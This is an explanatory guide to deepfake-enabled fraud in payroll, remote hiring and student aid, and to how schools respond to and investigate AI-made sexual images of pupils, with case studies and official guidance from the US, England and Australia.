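The best warning sign before payday is a change of bank details soon after a password reset or the registration of a new device. Binary Defense recommends an alert whenever this happens within 24 to 72 hours. Another sign is an account that signs in repeatedly over days or weeks and opens only payroll pages. Staff can spot both signs without recognizing a fake voice or email, but IT and payroll have to share their records, and in many organizations they don't.

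Before it accepts new bank details, the payroll office should also call the employee on a phone number that was on file before the request came in. In an invented example, a university that handles 120 changes a month at five minutes each would spend ten hours a month on these calls. An employee who has just opened a new account may get one salary payment by cheque or a few days late.

### Applicants who use another person's face

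An impostor may apply for a remote job under a stolen identity and use a face swap in the interview to match the photograph of the person whose identity was stolen. The FBI has described glitches in such interviews, but they give an impostor away only when the software is poor. In December 2025 the American Hospital Association warned that criminals use AI-made audio and video to get hospitals to hire malicious remote IT workers, according to the Rural Health Information Center's *AHA Warns of Deepfake AI Schemes*. Pellera (2026), a security company, cites research which found that North Korean workers using false identities have moved beyond IT into architecture and industrial design.

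In July 2024 KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who used a stolen identity. The engineer, apparently a North Korean, passed four video interviews, and the background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The company's laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived, and the security team isolated it within about half an hour of the first alert. By KnowBe4's account, the engineer had used AI to alter a stock photograph for the application, but AI use in the interviews has not been established.

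Employers' strongest check is to see the new hire and the identity document in the same room after the offer and before granting access, either at the office or through a trusted representative near the person's home. US employers already have to examine documents within three business days of a new hire's first day of paid work. Those enrolled in E-Verify, the government's system for confirming the right to work, may do this by live video, which is convenient but lets an impostor try a face swap again.

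HR should also phone former employers through their switchboards, not at numbers the applicant supplied. It should be wary of a late request to send the laptop to a new address, or of a salary account in another person's name. In several North Korean schemes, people in the United States received the laptops and kept them connected so that the workers abroad appeared to be local. An impostor can also send a stand-in to an in-person check, so the manager should compare the person who came with the one who later appears on camera.

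Employers should run the same checks on every new hire. An employer that singles out applicants because of an accent, a foreign name or a poor webcam will treat many genuine applicants unfairly and may break discrimination law.

### When the impostor is already on staff

An employer that suspects a current employee is an impostor should verify the person's identity before making an accusation. HR can ask the employee to bring identification to an office or a notary within a day or two, and IT can quietly limit their access to sensitive systems in the meantime. If there is evidence of theft or malicious software, the employer should act without waiting for the meeting.

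The leader of the response, with HR, IT and a lawyer, then takes these steps close together, because an impostor who notices one may copy data before the next:

1. Disable all of the person's accounts, end their sessions and lock the laptop remotely.
2. Replace every shared password and access key the person knew.
3. Preserve the laptop's data, sign-in records, application and interview notes.
4. Review what the person copied, and which colleagues or accounts they added.
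5. Report the case to the police, and tell the person whose identity the impostor used.

The lawyer should advise on unpaid wages, since an employer can breach sanctions by paying a North Korean worker, even unknowingly. The employer should also prepare for blackmail. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers, once discovered, had threatened to publish stolen data or code.

*Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes charges against three former senior managers of Telekom Malaysia's US subsidiary. Prosecutors allege four connected frauds worth more than $20 million in total. In one, the managers allegedly concealed that an employee had left in 2020 and, from August 2020 to May 2025, had his monthly salary paid into an account they controlled.

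When the managers finally recorded the departure in 2025, HR staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview. The managers allegedly recruited someone to play the departed employee. HR then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to show the employee's face as their own. The parent company investigated and reported the managers to prosecutors in early April 2026, and the arrests began on 20 April. The defendants are presumed innocent.

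If the allegations are true, HR was right to ask for more proof but had to rely on the managers to arrange it. A callback to a personal number from the employee's original file would probably have reached the real person. HR could also have asked whose name was on the salary account. Once a year, someone outside the local office can compare the payroll with sign-in records and leave requests, and investigate anyone who is paid but shows no sign of working. These checks would work equally well against an impostor in an ordinary disguise. The deepfake matters mainly because it makes a video call poor evidence that a remote employee exists.

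Prosecutors conditionally agreed not to charge the company in return for cooperation, restitution and three years of reporting any criminal conduct.

### Fake students

Investigators use the term "ghost students" for people who enrol under false identities to collect student aid. A thief uses a stolen name to enrol at a US college and file the FAFSA, the federal form for grants and loans. The college keeps what it is owed for tuition and pays the rest to the thief. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains that community colleges attract thieves because their low fees leave more cash to pay out. Online courses without live classes also let the thief avoid being seen.

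Wayne Chaw, who had taken coding classes at De Anza College in California a decade earlier, began receiving emails in January 2025 about a course he had not joined. Thieves had collected $1,395 in financial aid in his name. They had also submitted a homework assignment meant to prove that the student was real. They probably used a chatbot to do it, though nobody has shown this.

The FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million in stolen aid, according to ABC News' *It's appalling* (2026). That is only about $157 an account, so most of the accounts probably never produced a payment. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors announced the first charges in a national investigation, against five people accused of taking a combined $2.9 million. One defendant had pleaded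 not guilty, three had not entered pleas, and the fifth indictment was under seal. Money Talks News' *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that the fraudsters used AI to fill in applications, which remains an allegation. According to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026), investigators found the fraud through unusual patterns in the aid data, so they did not need to know who or what had written the applications.

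A college can look for similar patterns, such as several students who share a bank account, phone number or internet address, or a student who signs in from distant places within a short time. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) describes a suspect student in San Diego whose face matched a valid-looking ID on a Zoom call. Staff remained suspicious because the student's connection moved between Nairobi and Virginia within minutes. Officials suspect that AI or software that disguises a user's location is making fraud harder to detect, but have not established how this student did it.

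When a college suspects that an enrolled student is fake, it should first hold any cash aid, which stops the theft and lets a genuine student stay in class. It should then ask for identification by a set deadline. If the student is fake, the college closes the account, releases the seat, returns the aid and refers the case to the Education Department's inspector general. It should also quickly contact the person whose identity was used. In December, thieves used a Wisconsin man's identity to apply for about $10,000 in loans. He learned of it in January and expected missed payments to damage his credit by February.

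### Identity checks for student aid

Since June 2025 the US Department of Education has required more first-time applicants to prove their identity. On 26 April 2026 it began screening every FAFSA as the applicant fills it in. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk.

| Risk level | What the applicant must do | What the college receives |
|---|---|---|
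| Low | Nothing more | A normal record |
| Moderate | Nothing more | A normal record with a note suggesting a check |
| High | Show government ID and take a live picture on a phone or tablet | A normal record, or a rejected one if the check fails or the applicant skips it |
| Highest | Contact the college, since there is no online check | A rejected record |

The department also screened the 2026–27 forms it had already received and selected about 300,000 for verification. It expects that few genuine students will need help from their college, but has published no error rate. If one in twenty of those forms belonged to a genuine student, 15,000 people would have to prove who they were. According to Federal Student Aid, a college cannot pay federal aid to a selected student until verification is complete, so a genuine student can go weeks without money for rent.

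Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) states that a college must help any admitted or enrolled student who asks to clear a rejected FAFSA form, and must offer a remote option to those who cannot come in person. But a college must repay any aid it sent to a fraudster, even if it had no warning. In *Debriefing ED's New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Measures*, a podcast from NASFAA, the association of financial aid administrators, the Education Department's Aaron Lemon-Strauss said it would look into colleges that clear rejected forms far more often than others. A cautious aid officer may therefore turn away a genuine student. A college can reduce that risk by recording how it checked each student and having a second officer review refusals.

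California offers the best evidence on whether tighter controls work. Its community colleges' losses of federal aid to fraud fell from nearly $5.6 million between January and March 2025 to just under $1.5 million in spring 2026, according to CalMatters. Only about half of students had verified their identity by May 2026, before the check became compulsory on 1 July. Better filtering and detection software probably account for some of the fall, and fewer attempts may also have contributed. Nobody can count the fraudsters colleges never caught. The department claimed that its policy had prevented more than $171 million of fraud in California, but a state official said the policy had made no difference there, and the head of a company that sells detection software to the colleges said the figure had no basis.

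### Weighing stricter checks against their costs

Even in the worst months, fraudsters took less than 1% of the aid that California's community colleges paid out. That is a good reason to check some students closely, but a weak one for delaying everyone's money. The fraud also harms people who never applied, such as Chaw, and students who cannot get a place. *Inside the 'ghost student' scam* (Osunsami, Bruggeman and Kohlberg, 2026) describes a class in San Jose with 50 seats and six real students.

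False suspicions also harm real students. A journalism student at East Los Angeles College said his college had wrongly dropped him from a class over suspected fraud, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Getting significantly worse*. The Guardsman's *City College Strengthens Defense Against 'Ghost Students'* reports that staff at City College of San Francisco flagged 2,459 of 28,058 students in autumn 2025 and confirmed 112 cases of aid fraud. These figures do not give an error rate, because some of the other flagged students were surely fakes whom the college stopped before they received aid. The college has since given dropped students three days to prove their identity, down from seven. That frees seats sooner, but a student can rarely replace a lost driving licence in three days.

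Some people cannot pass a strict document check. A California official told CalMatters (2025) that many students may lack documents because they are homeless, undocumented or leaving foster care. Undocumented students cannot get federal aid, but a college that requires ID for admission could also keep them out of class. The federal camera check requires a phone or tablet, which can be borrowed, and the department does not exempt prisoners. Lemon-Strauss said the department will not accept school or college ID cards.

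Keeping copies of passports and face scans harms privacy, and thieves can use stolen copies to impersonate people. Canvas, a learning platform that many California colleges use, went offline after a hack in May 2026, and its owner made a deal with the hackers over students' data. A hospital help desk or HR office should look at the identity document, record who checked it and when, and keep no copy unless the law requires one. If a contractor does the check, the contract should set a date for deleting the images.

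An organization should match the strictness of a check to what it is about to hand over. Reading a timetable needs little proof, but registering a new sign-in device, changing a salary account or paying out a cash grant needs a check that a copied face or voice cannot pass. For these requests, the organization should offer at least two routes of similar strength, such as a visit in person or confirmation by a supervisor, teacher or social worker whom it contacts itself. It should also set a deadline for deciding, so that genuine nurses, employees and students do not wait indefinitely because staff are afraid to approve a request.

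## The first day after fake sexual images of students appear

A school cannot remove a fake sexual image by itself, because the copies are on phones and services that other people control. The child it harms may have found out only an hour ago. On the first day, the school can keep her safe, record where the image has spread, call the authorities who have legal power over phones and platforms, and help her family get copies removed. It can also add to the harm, for example by copying the image as evidence or by questioning a suspect so early that he has time to wipe his phone.

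### Why pupils do not tell an adult

Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew someone who had been the target of a fake sexual image while under 18, and one in 17 had been a target themselves. While 62% of respondents said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, only 34% of the actual victims had done so. The second figure is based on about 70 victims and could be off by about ten percentage points, but even then, victims tell their parents much less often than young people expect to.

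eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026), advice from Australia's online safety regulator, lists shame, self-blame and the fear that adults will blame the victim, disbelieve her or dismiss a fake picture as harmless among the barriers to telling an adult. The UK Council for Internet Safety's *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes* (2024), the main advice for schools in England, warns that a pupil who tells a teacher has probably already tried to solve the problem alone. In one example, an 11-year-old boy has not told his parents about a picture in case they take his phone away. These reasons come from people who work with victims, and Thorn's figures do not show how common each one is.

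Some victims stay silent because they do not know the picture exists, and friends often know first. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, about five girls at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, quotes messages in which a boy tells friends that his parents have taken his phone. He had admitted to his parents that he spent money, but not what he spent it on, while his friends knew about the app.

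A school should act on a friend's report, an anonymous tip or a rumour that a teacher overhears just as it would on the victim's own account. It can also promise not to punish pupils who report having received a picture, which removes one reason for them to stay silent.

### The first hour

A pupil may tell any adult, including a receptionist or a sports coach. That adult listens, does not ask to see the picture and walks with the pupil to the child protection lead (in English schools, the designated safeguarding lead). If the pupil holds out a phone, the adult can say, "You don't need to show me." The adult should not promise secrecy or discuss the matter with other colleagues, but can promise to tell the pupil before telling anyone else.

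The child protection lead needs enough information to judge the danger and trace the picture. eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse, including sexual extortion* (2026) lists what to find out, including who is involved, which platforms and accounts have shared the material, how widely it has spread, whether an adult is involved and what would help the pupil feel safe. The questions need careful wording because a frightened child may take a neutral question as an accusation.

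| Ask or say | Avoid | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me what happened." | "Why did you post that photo?" | The question blames her for an ordinary photograph |
| "Where did you hear about it, and who else has seen it?" | "Can you get someone to send it to you?" | She or a friend could commit an offence |
| "Has anyone asked you for money or more pictures?" | "Is it really you?" | The response is the same for a real picture and a fake one |
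| "What would help you feel safe today?" | "It's only a fake." | It dismisses the harm |

Britain's National Crime Agency states in its June 2026 guide for professionals, *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence*, that staff are not responsible for working out how someone made a picture. This spares the pupil from having to prove that the body is not hers.

If someone is blackmailing her, the lead calls the police at once. The pupil should keep the messages but stop replying, and she should not pay or send anything else. The blackmailer may be an adult stranger posing as another teenager, so the school should not assume that a classmate is responsible.

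The lead, or a school counsellor if one can come immediately, should also ask whether the pupil has thought about hurting or killing herself. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked, although many teachers fear that the question will plant the idea. If she says yes, one adult stays with her while another calls a parent and the local crisis or emergency service. A pupil who says no in the morning may feel differently that night, when classmates are messaging one another, so the counsellor should ask again before she goes home and make sure she has the number of a helpline that answers at night.

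The pupil then chooses a member of staff she trusts as her named adult. This person sits with her, explains each step before it happens, passes on news and arranges for her to miss a lesson if she wants to. It helps if the named adult is not the child protection lead, who will spend much of the day on the phone. The UK Council wants pupils to have a sense of control over the reporting process, and small choices can help, such as who phones her mother and whether she stays at school. The school should not send her home unless she asks to go, because other pupils may read her absence as guilt and she may spend the day alone with her phone.

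### The evidence rule

Staff must not copy, forward, print, photograph, screenshot or save a fake sexual image of a pupil, or go looking for it. In England and Wales it is an offence to make, possess, show or distribute an indecent image of anyone under 18, including a computer-made picture that looks like a photograph. The National Crime Agency says possessing a cartoon or drawing of this kind can also be illegal.

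US federal law bans sexually explicit pictures altered to show an identifiable child. It gives a defence to a person who has fewer than three such images, shows them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroys or reports them. The defence could protect a teacher who receives a picture without warning, but not one who collects ten for a disciplinary file. Not every nude picture counts as sexually explicit under the federal law, and state laws differ, but a teacher cannot settle on the day whether a picture is illegal and should treat every one as if it were.

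The rule also protects the victim, who eSafety points out may feel violated again each time someone views the picture. The school doesn't need a copy, because the police can get the original from a phone or a platform, along with the account that sent it and the time. A screenshot preserves much less of that information.

Instead of saving the picture, staff add these details to the incident log:

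- the username and display name of each account, since a user can change the display name in seconds
- the address of the page, or the name of the app and the group chat
- when someone posted the picture and when each witness saw it
- a one-sentence description, based on what pupils have said
- who has seen or received it, and which phones or computers hold it

An invented log entry might read: "10.05. Pupil B says that an account with the display name 'Ghost' posted a picture in a Snapchat group of 14 people at about 9.30 last night. She says it shows Pupil A's face, from the netball team photo, on a nude body. No member of staff has seen it." This gives the police a witness, a platform, a time and a number of recipients, and the school can use the same details in a removal request. The school may copy a threatening message that contains no picture, because it is ordinary evidence.

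The UK Council allows the child protection lead to view a picture in three situations: when there is no other way to decide whether to involve the authorities, when a removal report requires it, and when a pupil has already shown it to staff or it has turned up on the school's own system. The lead must first discuss the decision with a senior colleague, have a second adult in the room who does not look at the picture, and sign a record of the reasons. These situations will rarely arise with a fake sexual image, because the pupil's account is normally enough to justify calling the police.

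If a staff member has already taken a screenshot, the UK Council advises the school to contact the police and explain. Quietly deleting it could look like concealment. If the picture appears in a school mailbox, the IT department should leave it alone, block access to the message and ask the police what to do with it.

### Parents, phones and the police

Schools in England and Australia should tell the victim's parents early, unless doing so would put her at risk. Some parents will punish or hurt a daughter over a sexual image, even a fake one. If the pupil fears this, the school should decide with social services or the police who tells the family and when. Otherwise she can choose to call her parents herself, call them with the lead or let the lead call.

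The caller should say what the school knows, what it has done and who the family's contact is. The caller should also explain the evidence rule, because many parents will want to find the picture or keep a copy for a lawyer. Parents should not confront the suspected pupil's family, who might then delete the evidence.

The school should ask every witness whether the pictures show anyone else. If they do, it should call each further victim's home and assign the student a named adult the same day. The first count will probably be too low, so the school should avoid telling families how many victims there are.

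eSafety puts the police first in its order of reporting because they can seize devices and conduct interviews. The school asks for a reference number and records it with the officer's name and the time. In England the call often goes through the local multi-agency safeguarding hub, where police and social workers handle referrals together. An American school can call local police or its regional Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) Task Force, part of a national network of police units that specialize in such cases. It can also report to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Many states require a separate report to a child abuse hotline, and a report to one body may not satisfy the duty to inform another.

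The school should call the police before anyone speaks to the suspected pupil. A warning gives him a chance to delete the pictures, close his accounts or agree on a story with friends. If the police cannot say the same day how to proceed, the school can keep him apart from the girl in the pictures and tell him not to contact her. It can decide on a punishment later.

Staff should not scroll through anyone's phone. If the school's rules allow it to take the suspected pupil's phone, an adult should collect it in front of a witness, note the time and lock it away. The UK Council recommends disconnecting it from Wi-Fi and mobile data and switching it off immediately, so that nobody can erase the pictures remotely. However, police software can often extract less from a locked phone that has been restarted. eSafety recommends keeping the phone under observation, with a witness, until the police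 arrive, and getting the passcode if possible. The police officer who takes the school's call can say which method the local force prefers.

The victim should keep her phone unless the police ask for it, and she should not delete anything, because it may hold useful messages. She uses it to reach her friends, and some pupils don't report because they fear their phones will be taken. Taking hers would confirm that fear.

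### How official advice differs between countries

American schools take most of their procedures from state law and district policy. NCMEC's educator guide, *AI & Child Safety Online*, lists pictures that classmates make and share as a main risk. The Online Child Exploitation Prevention Initiative, a group of ICAC members, researchers and educators, formed in 2023 to agree on a consistent prevention message, according to Tech & Learning's *AI Deepfake Explicit Images of Students*. An Associated Press report by Hollingsworth describes a six-step reminder that includes informing platforms, recording who is spreading the picture but not downloading it, limiting social media and directing victims to help.

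| Question | England | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to call the police | The 2024 advice leaves some cases to the school; the 2026 guide includes a police report | Police first, then eSafety | Depends on state law and local agreements |
| May staff view the picture? | Only the child protection lead, in three situations | They should avoid it | No federal exception for teachers |
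| Should staff interview pupils? | The lead may, to assess the risk | No formal interviews or written statements | District policy; the police may ask the school to wait |
| May staff search a phone? | The law allows it without parental consent | Wait for a parent's consent or the police if the pupil refuses | A public school's search must be reasonable |
| Should pupils delete the picture? | Yes in the 2024 advice if no agency is involved; no in the 2026 guide | Staff should not delete it | Ask the police first |

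The English documents conflict on whether schools should report to the police because they were written for different cases. The UK Council wrote mainly for pupils who share pictures of themselves, sometimes willingly, and wanted to avoid criminalising them. It lets a school handle a case alone if there is no sign of coercion, an adult, violence, sexual acts involving a child under 13, or immediate danger. But it also says schools should always refer cases with abusive features to the police, and a fake sexual image of a classmate who never agreed to it is hard to describe as anything but abusive. The National Crime Agency wrote specifically about AI-made pictures and includes a police report among its steps.

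Since September 2026, England's statutory guidance has required schools to treat AI-made sexual images of children as safeguarding incidents, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. An English school should therefore follow the newer advice and call the police.

The advice on whether pupils should delete the picture is harder to reconcile. If pupils in a group chat delete it at once, they can't forward it, but the police may lose proof of who sent it. If they keep it, they go on possessing an illegal image. The school can give the police the list of recipients, ask for a decision the same day, and meanwhile tell those pupils not to open, show or forward the picture. Once the police agree, the pupils delete it from their phones, cloud backups and "recently deleted" folders and confirm that they have.

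When a crime is suspected, Australia's advice not to interview pupils formally is safer, because an interview by untrained staff can alert a suspect or confuse a witness's memory. The school still has to learn enough to protect other victims, so staff can ask a witness where she saw the picture and who else was in it, and leave the full statement to the police.

### Getting the pictures removed

The fastest way to request removal is usually through the platform where the picture appeared. The victim or her parent reports it in the app, chooses the category for sexual images of a minor and keeps the report number. The school can supply the account names, addresses and times from its log.

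In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025 gave platforms a year to create a process for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate picture, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the Act, this duty covers both real and AI-made pictures on social media, messaging services and apps for sharing images or video. The Act does not cover email or internet providers.

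A valid request is in writing and contains four things, the last three of which the National Law Review also sets out:

1. the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person in the picture or someone authorized to act for her
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
3. a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication
4. her contact details, or those of the person acting for her

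A parent might write: "The account 'Ghost' posted an altered picture of my daughter in this group at about 9.30 p.m. on 6 October. It shows her face on a nude body. I believe in good faith that she did not consent to its publication." The request does not have to include the picture or prove that it is fake. If the platform receives a complete request at 12.20 on Wednesday, it has until 12.20 on Friday to remove the picture. The 48 hours may not begin if the request lacks a link or account name, so noting these details carefully in the morning can save a day.

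A platform that misses the deadline faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The family can complain through an FTC website, but the removal rules do not let them sue the platform. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reported that the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites in May 2026. The letters impose no penalty, and it is too early to say how well the threat of one works against sites whose owners are anonymous or abroad.

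In Australia, the regulator eSafety can require removal of the images. A pupil, someone she authorizes, or the parent of a child under 16 can report the picture, and eSafety advises schools to get a police reference number first if they can. Cyber Daily reports that eSafety has a 98% success rate in removing such material. That rate can only cover reported material, and eSafety can't remove a picture saved on a classmate's phone.

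### How matching by digital fingerprint works

NCMEC runs a free service that is also called Take It Down but is separate from the Act. It helps people block nude or sexual pictures of themselves that someone made when they were under 18, even if nobody has posted the pictures yet. The pupil selects the picture on her own device, and the tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. The picture never leaves her device. NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms, which compare it with the hashes of files on their services and can remove any matches.

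The simplest type of fingerprint scrambles the file's data so that changing a single pixel produces a completely different result, which means it finds only exact copies. Another type, a perceptual hash, describes how the picture looks. To calculate a basic version, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which makes 64 digits. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three digits, which the software can still count as a match. Cropping off half the picture, mirroring it or adding a large caption might change 25, and the software would miss it. If the platform accepted looser matches, it would catch more altered copies but also remove more unrelated pictures.

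Fingerprint matching cannot find a new fake. If a classmate puts the same photograph through a nudify app again, the app generates a different body, so the new image has a different fingerprint and the pupil has to submit it too.

Matching also misses many private chats. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones of the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the platform cannot check pictures on its servers. Some private chats are not encrypted this way, and a platform can check files in them if it chooses to. Pictures that pupils send from phone to phone over a direct wireless connection never reach a platform. Public sites that do not take part in the service will not check for the fingerprint.

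A victim of a fake sexual image may not have the file. Unlike a girl who took a picture of herself and can select it on her phone, she has usually only heard about the one a classmate made. Staff should not ask a friend to send it to her. She can request its removal without a copy by giving the account and time. In Britain, she can also report the web address through Report Remove, a service from Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. If the British police seize the picture, they can add it to a national database and share its digital fingerprint with technology companies.

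### Lancaster Country Day School

Two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, used an AI app to make sexual pictures of girls they knew. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office identified 60 victims, 48 of them students at the school and all but one under 18. Police found 347 images and videos in the records of Discord, a chat platform.

| Date | Event |
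|---|---|
| November 2023 | One boy apparently sends a picture to the wrong Discord chat, where other pupils are members. An anonymous tip, which names a pupil, reaches the school |
| May 2024 | The school receives more information about the same allegations. Parents go to the police |
| 4 June 2024 | The school reports to ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline |
| November 2024 | Parents sue the school. The head and the board president resign the next day |
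| 5 December 2024 | Prosecutors announce charges against the two boys and none against the school |
| 25 March 2026 | A judge orders probation for both boys |
| 15 June 2026 | Victims and parents sue the school in federal court |

The tip came through Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous reporting program, and mentioned Discord. According to Fortune (2024), the head at the time told police the accused pupil had denied the allegations. The school did not call the police or ChildLine that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) reports that one mother learned what had happened when she picked up her daughter from school and found her crying. She told the principal she would call the police if the school did not.

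The District Attorney concluded that the law had not required the school to report. Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse exempted most harm by one child to another, and the list of crimes that staff must report despite that exemption did not include the ones in this case. She urged legislators to close the gap. The state Senate passed a bill to do so in November 2025 (Downard, 2025, *Pa. bill closing ‘gap’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*), and the House passed one in May 2026.

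In a complaint amended on 23 November 2026, 13 girls and 18 parents allege that the school did little more than interview the accused boy. They say it did not question other pupils, check devices or tell the parents of possible victims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). They also allege that the boys kept making pictures until at least May 2024. No court has ruled on these claims.

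The school asked the court in July 2026 to dismiss the case. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argues that the tip had also gone to the state Attorney General's office, and that this office counts as law enforcement and could have investigated or told local police. The school also says it reported the findings of its own inquiry to that office in December 2023.

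If both accounts are accurate, two institutions had the tip and each could have assumed the other would act. Calling local police directly and getting a case number takes a few minutes and removes that doubt. It also leads to better evidence, because the school had only a rumour and a denial, while the police could get a warrant for a phone and obtain Discord's records. Nobody has published how many of the 347 files date from after the tip, so it is unknown how many pictures an earlier call would have prevented.

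In March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, among other offences. The judge gave each of them six months' probation and 60 hours of community service. They must also pay $12,000 toward the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. More than 100 pupils and parents attended the hearing. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) describes girls who had to identify their own faces for detectives, and one whose friends had all moved to other schools.

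Another victim told the court that girls had confided in one of the boys, who expressed sympathy, before anyone knew he had helped make the pictures. This is a strong reason to keep the names of victims and suspects to the few staff who need them, and to give each victim an adult to talk to so that she doesn't have to rely on her friends.

### One day at an invented school

The timeline below is for Hillcrest High, a fictional American public school with 900 students. In it, the police respond quickly and the mother answers her phone, which will not always happen.

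| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8.40 | A 15-year-old tells her art teacher that a nude picture of her is in a group chat. The teacher does not ask to see it and walks with her to the child protection lead |
| 8.50 | The lead asks what happened, whether anyone has threatened her and whether she has thought of hurting herself. She says no to both. She chooses the art teacher as her named adult, and a colleague takes the class |
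| 9.10 | The lead starts the log and tells the principal |
| 9.20 | The lead calls the police and then the state child abuse hotline, and writes down both reference numbers. The officer asks the school not to question the suspected boy |
| 9.35 | The pupil and the lead phone her mother together and explain why nobody should save the picture |
| 10.00 | The friend who saw the picture gives the account name, the group, the time and the number of members. She says that two other girls are in similar pictures |
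| 10.20 | The lead speaks to the two girls separately, asks each the same safety questions and calls their parents. Each girl chooses a named adult |
| 11.15 | At the officer's request, the assistant principal collects the boy's phone in front of a witness and locks it away without looking through it. The officer then agrees that the school may call his parents |
| 12.00 | The first girl's mother arrives. She reports the picture in the app and sends a written request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The lead notes 12.20 as the start of the 48 hours |
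| 1.30 | The officer tells the school which pupils should keep their messages and which may delete the picture. The lead calls those pupils in one at a time |
| 2.15 | Staff receive a short note with no names. It states the rule against copying and tells them where to send a worried pupil |
| 2.45 | The counsellor asks each girl again about self-harm, agrees on a plan for the evening and gives her a crisis line number |
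| 4.00 | The lead, the principal and the counsellor go through the log and assign each unfinished task to a person |
| 8.00 | The lead phones the three families to ask how the girls are and whether the picture has appeared anywhere new |

The order of steps changes if a report comes in at 9 p.m. on a Friday. The lead or deputy, working from home with the paper contact list, first makes sure that an adult is with the pupil, then calls the police and helps the family send the removal request. The request should go out that night because pupils have the whole weekend to pass the picture on, but conversations with witnesses can wait until Monday if the police agree.

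## Investigating and disciplining those who make or share fake sexual images

By the second morning, the police may have a phone, the platform has received a removal request and each victim has a named adult. The school must still find out what each pupil did and decide what to do about it. This can take weeks, and the victim and the suspected pupil may sit in the same classroom during that time.

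### Who made it, who shared it and who only received it

When a fake sexual image appears in a group chat of 14 pupils, one may have made it, one may have asked for it, two may have forwarded it and ten may only have received it. If the school punishes all 14 alike, those ten learn not to report the next image.

| Part played | What can show it | What the school might do |
|---|---|---|
| Made the image | An admission, a payment to a nudify app, the original photograph on his device | Full disciplinary process |
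| Asked for it or supplied the photograph | Messages sent before the image appeared | Full process, on a narrower charge |
| Forwarded it or showed it to others | Witnesses, message times, recipients' phones | Full process, weighing how far it went |
| Received it and said nothing | Membership of the chat | A talk with the pupil and parents |
| Received it and reported it | The report | Protection from reprisals |

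The account that posted an image does not prove who made it. The pupil who owns the account may have received the image from someone else, lent out his phone or lost control of the account. A pupil who forwarded the image also has a reason to say someone else made it, so the school needs a second source before it believes him.

Identifying the original photograph can narrow the list of suspects. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Lancaster case, the families allege the boys used yearbooks, school photographs, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats. Anyone can copy a yearbook photograph, but a still from a video chat suggests that someone on the call took it. Without anyone looking at the fake, the investigator can ask witnesses which photograph it seemed to come from, and ask the victim who had that photograph.

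Once the police agree to interviews, two adults should speak to each pupil separately, ask open questions and write down the answers. They should not reveal who reported the image or promise leniency in return for a name.

### Sixth Ward Middle School

Investigators may also fail to find any image, as happened at a school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, in August 2025. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, describe how a 13-year-old went to the counsellor to support two friends who had heard that boys were sharing AI-made nudes of them. She did not at first realize that there were images of her too.

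None of the girls had seen the images. They accused a classmate and two pupils from other schools based on what boys had told them. Staff interviewed several pupils, but nobody admitted anything. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. The boys were using Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them, so the empty search was weak evidence that the images did not exist.

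| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025, about 7 a.m. | The girls report to the counsellor |
| Afternoon | The girl asks to phone her father and, by her account, staff refuse. The principal checks again at 2 p.m. and finds no images |
| About 2.15 p.m. | On the school bus, the girl sees the boy showing the images to a friend. She hits him, and two classmates join in |
| Following weeks | Detectives get search warrants and find fake nudes of eight girls and two adults |
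| 15 September | A school panel expels the girl for 89 school days. The sheriff charges the first boy with ten counts of sharing AI-made images |
| 5 November | The school board hears her appeal and lets her return on probation |
| December | The sheriff charges a second boy with the same offences |

At the disciplinary hearing, the girl's lawyers asked why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone and why the school had let him ride the same bus. The principal answered, "Kids lie a lot," and said there had been no images when she checked. The superintendent later said bus video showed at least six pupils passing the images around.

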